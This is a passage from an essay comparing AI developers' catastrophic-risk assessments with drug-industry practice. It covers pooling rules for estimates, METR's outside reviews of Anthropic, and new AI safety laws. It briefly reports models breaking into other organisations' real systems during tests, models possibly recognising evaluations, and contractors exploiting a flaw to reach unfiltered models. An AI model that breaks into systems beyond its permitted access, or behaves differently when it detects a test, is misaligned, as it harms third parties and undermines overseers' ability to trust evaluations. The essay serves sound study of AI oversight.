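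The risk is green by majority vote. It is also green if the team numbers the bands 1, 2 and 3 and averages them, because the result, 1.4, rounds to 1. The model therefore passes under the matrix, but it would fail if the team used the arithmetic mean of the same estimates. The hospital manager's 10% accounts for 2 of the 2.94 percentage points in that mean, but on the grid it counts for no more than the tester's 3%.

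The matrix can also hide an improvement. If the developer paid for better backups at the hospitals and the manager's estimate fell from 10% to 2.5%, the arithmetic mean would drop to 1.44% and the model would pass, but the matrix would still show three greens and two ambers.

### What would change the decision

Suppose the developer chose the arithmetic mean in advance. The model fails, so the developer can't release it as planned, but the written reasons show which evidence to look for next. The assessors disagree mainly about how quickly hospitals could restore their records and whether criminals are short of technical skill.

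The team writes down what it would do with each possible answer before it has one. If most hospitals in a drill restored their records within 72 hours, the manager would lower their estimate from 10% to 4%. The mean would be 1.74%, and the developer could release the model. To test the other point, the developer could ask people with ordinary hacking skills to attack a copy of a hospital network, half of them with the model and half without. If the model made a big difference, the investigator would raise their estimate from 0.5% to 4%. The mean would be 3.64% and the median 3%, so the model would fail under either rule.

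These commitments aren't binding, and an assessor may find a good reason to depart from them. But the assessor then has to explain the change, which makes an unwelcome result harder to dismiss.

### How much of this do developers already do?

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, because it publishes the most detailed risk assessments. Other developers may do some of these things privately. The left column lists advice from ICH's training slides for drug companies.

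| Advice to drug companies | Do AI developers do it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Define the risk question first | Partly | Anthropic's reports must specify the threats they cover, but needn't give a time period or a probability |
| Let people work alone before they discuss | Not in the published procedures | At Anthropic, specialists draft, colleagues criticise and two executives decide |
| Record the reason for each rating | Some do | Anthropic and Cohere publish reasons, while NVIDIA's template has no space for evidence |
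| Give no credit to controls that aren't well established | Partly | Anthropic must discuss how effective its safeguards are, but it missed the contractors' platforms |
| Choose a higher rating when uncertainty is significant | Sometimes | OpenAI tightened security around Astra before it had confirmed the danger |
| Justify cut-offs scientifically | Rarely | None of the twelve frameworks evaluated in 2025 stated an acceptable probability of harm |
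| Review the risk when there is new data | Yes, at Anthropic | It reports every three to six months and must revisit some of its earlier decisions |

Developers do best at giving written reasons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misaligned models in numbered claims and includes a section on how the argument could be wrong. However, its headings express likelihood in words. One claim is that severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It rests on four supporting claims, two using "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

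Four weak arguments can combine into a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose a reader initially puts the risk at 50%, and any one of the arguments alone would lower that to 20%. Four independent arguments would lower it to about 0.4%. If they all depend on the same tests, and the model recognised those tests, the reader should stay at about 20%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. With numbers, a reader could see how much that limitation matters.

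In the August report, Anthropic also raised a rating for the sake of caution. It changed the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after several of its models had broken into real systems during tests. According to The Next Web, it added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". This follows the spirit of ICH's advice, but it makes one rating reflect both the level of risk and the uncertainty about it. Anthropic did at least explain why the rating had changed. Senior people at the company disagreed about the decision, and separate written estimates would have shown how far apart they were.

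The report gives less reason for confidence about cut-offs. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker. Since May it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but it also appears to have changed the verdict. A drug company that moved a cut-off from 100 to 150 just after scoring 120 would be expected to explain the change.

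### Where the comparison with medicines is weakest

An assessment of a filling line deals mostly with accidents, but an AI developer also faces attackers who look for gaps in its safeguards. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors and used the unfiltered models there. That month it learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. Because attackers keep looking for gaps, the filter in the hospital case gets credit for only three months.

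An AI developer has to keep some of the reasons for its judgments secret, because publishing exactly which attacks got past its filter would help the next attacker. This leaves outsiders with less to check. A drug company, by contrast, writes down its reasons for colleagues and inspectors and loses little if they become public.

ICH advises drug companies to tie each occurrence rating to real incidents. This is partly possible for the hospital case, because criminals already attack hospitals and a forecaster can start from how often they succeed. There is no such record for an engineered pandemic, so the same procedure would produce five numbers based on much less evidence. They would still be useful for showing how much forecasters disagree, but a developer would have little reason to trust the average.

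The drug industry's approach also depends on correcting mistakes later. If a rating turns out to be too low, the company can recall the batch and revise the worksheet. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded or stolen. Developers also have to decide before they have the evidence that would settle the matter. When METR (2026), the nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report, it agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because nobody had reported the model doing so since its release. That was reasonable evidence for a review in May, but it didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide.

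Models change much faster than factories, too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, and the company was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments. Careful review also takes time. METR's verdict on the research abilities of the models Anthropic had in mid-July came out 16 weeks later, on November 5. By September 1, METR had already tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

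These differences make the estimates less reliable, but the procedure is still worth using. A clear question and a pooling rule chosen in advance are, if anything, more useful when the data are poor, because a biased assessor is then less constrained by evidence. The advice to rely on past incidents and fix mistakes at the next review transfers least well.

The engineer who gave the lowest estimate in the hospital case works for the company that wants to sell the model. The engineer may be right, and may know the safeguards better than anyone, but a reader can't tell whether the estimate reflects that knowledge or the company's interest in a sale. Drug companies face the same commercial pressure, and the main protection against it there is an inspector.

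### Who checks the assessors

Outside reviewers of AI models have mostly depended on the developers' permission. A medicines inspector, by contrast, can visit a factory, ask for the risk assessments and compare them with the production line without relying on the company's goodwill. A manufacturer that does badly enough can lose its licence.

Even so, they have found real problems. In its review of the February report, METR judged that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of that evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This was probably an honest mistake, but it favoured the company, and Anthropic had not caught it in its own review.

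Preparing evidence for an outside reviewer can expose gaps in an assessment before the reviewer gives any feedback. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth case in August, after it assembled transcripts for METR and noticed that its first search had missed some. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

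The terms of these reviews vary. For its check of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked without pay and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the summary before both sides agreed on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the August report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing. Anthropic gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, more access than the independent reviewers, letting it read internal messages and code before criticising the same section.

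Anthropic has since tried to close this gap. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that in October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. The first results came on November 5, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public can't check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so as not to help competitors.

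Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last point is the most serious, since a drug company can't dismiss its inspector. The charge that METR is too friendly is harder to reconcile with what it has published, including its judgment that the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion was inadequate.

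### What the law requires

The new American laws focus on disclosure. Under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims (GovAI, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). A proposed California bill, the Assure Act, would go further (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, December 2026).

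New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and all developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption may make companies more candid, but outside forecasters can't use the reports to estimate how often these incidents occur.

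The hospital attack might not meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. The definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and it covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed the model at each step, the attack could kill 150 patients and arguably still fall outside the definition.

New York plans some independent checking by a new research centre at Binghamton, which will evaluate advanced models and help the state review companies' frameworks, according to 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026). Depending on how much access the centre gets, it could become the nearest American equivalent of a medicines inspectorate for AI.

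The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is at least as safe as a comparable one or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. But the code still accepts risk estimates expressed in words rather than numbers.

Williams and Freund note that these American and European rules build on the companies' own frameworks. A regulator who checks whether a company has followed its framework will therefore rely on the scales in that framework.

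### What independence can't fix

An independent assessor has less reason to skew an estimate. If an outsider with the same knowledge replaced the safeguards engineer and estimated 1.5% instead of 0.2%, the developer would learn something about how much the engineer's loyalties had affected the estimate. Outsiders can also refuse to count untested safeguards as reducing risk when everyone inside the company is in a hurry to launch.

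Independent evaluators still have to interpret the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Two such teams could reach different verdicts even with no conflict of interest.

Making assessors independent would not fix the scale. If all five assessors in the hospital case were outsiders with no stake in the result and gave the same five numbers, the model would still pass by the median, fail by the arithmetic mean and be rated green on the matrix. An impartial auditor who used NVIDIA's formula would still score a slow pandemic as less severe than an exploding flask.

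A reviewer can catch these faults only by checking the method as well as the ratings. Anthropic's policy allows this, because it asks external reviewers to comment on the "analytical rigor" of a Risk Report. The policy's yearly third-party check covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, so a developer that carefully filled in a flawed matrix would pass.
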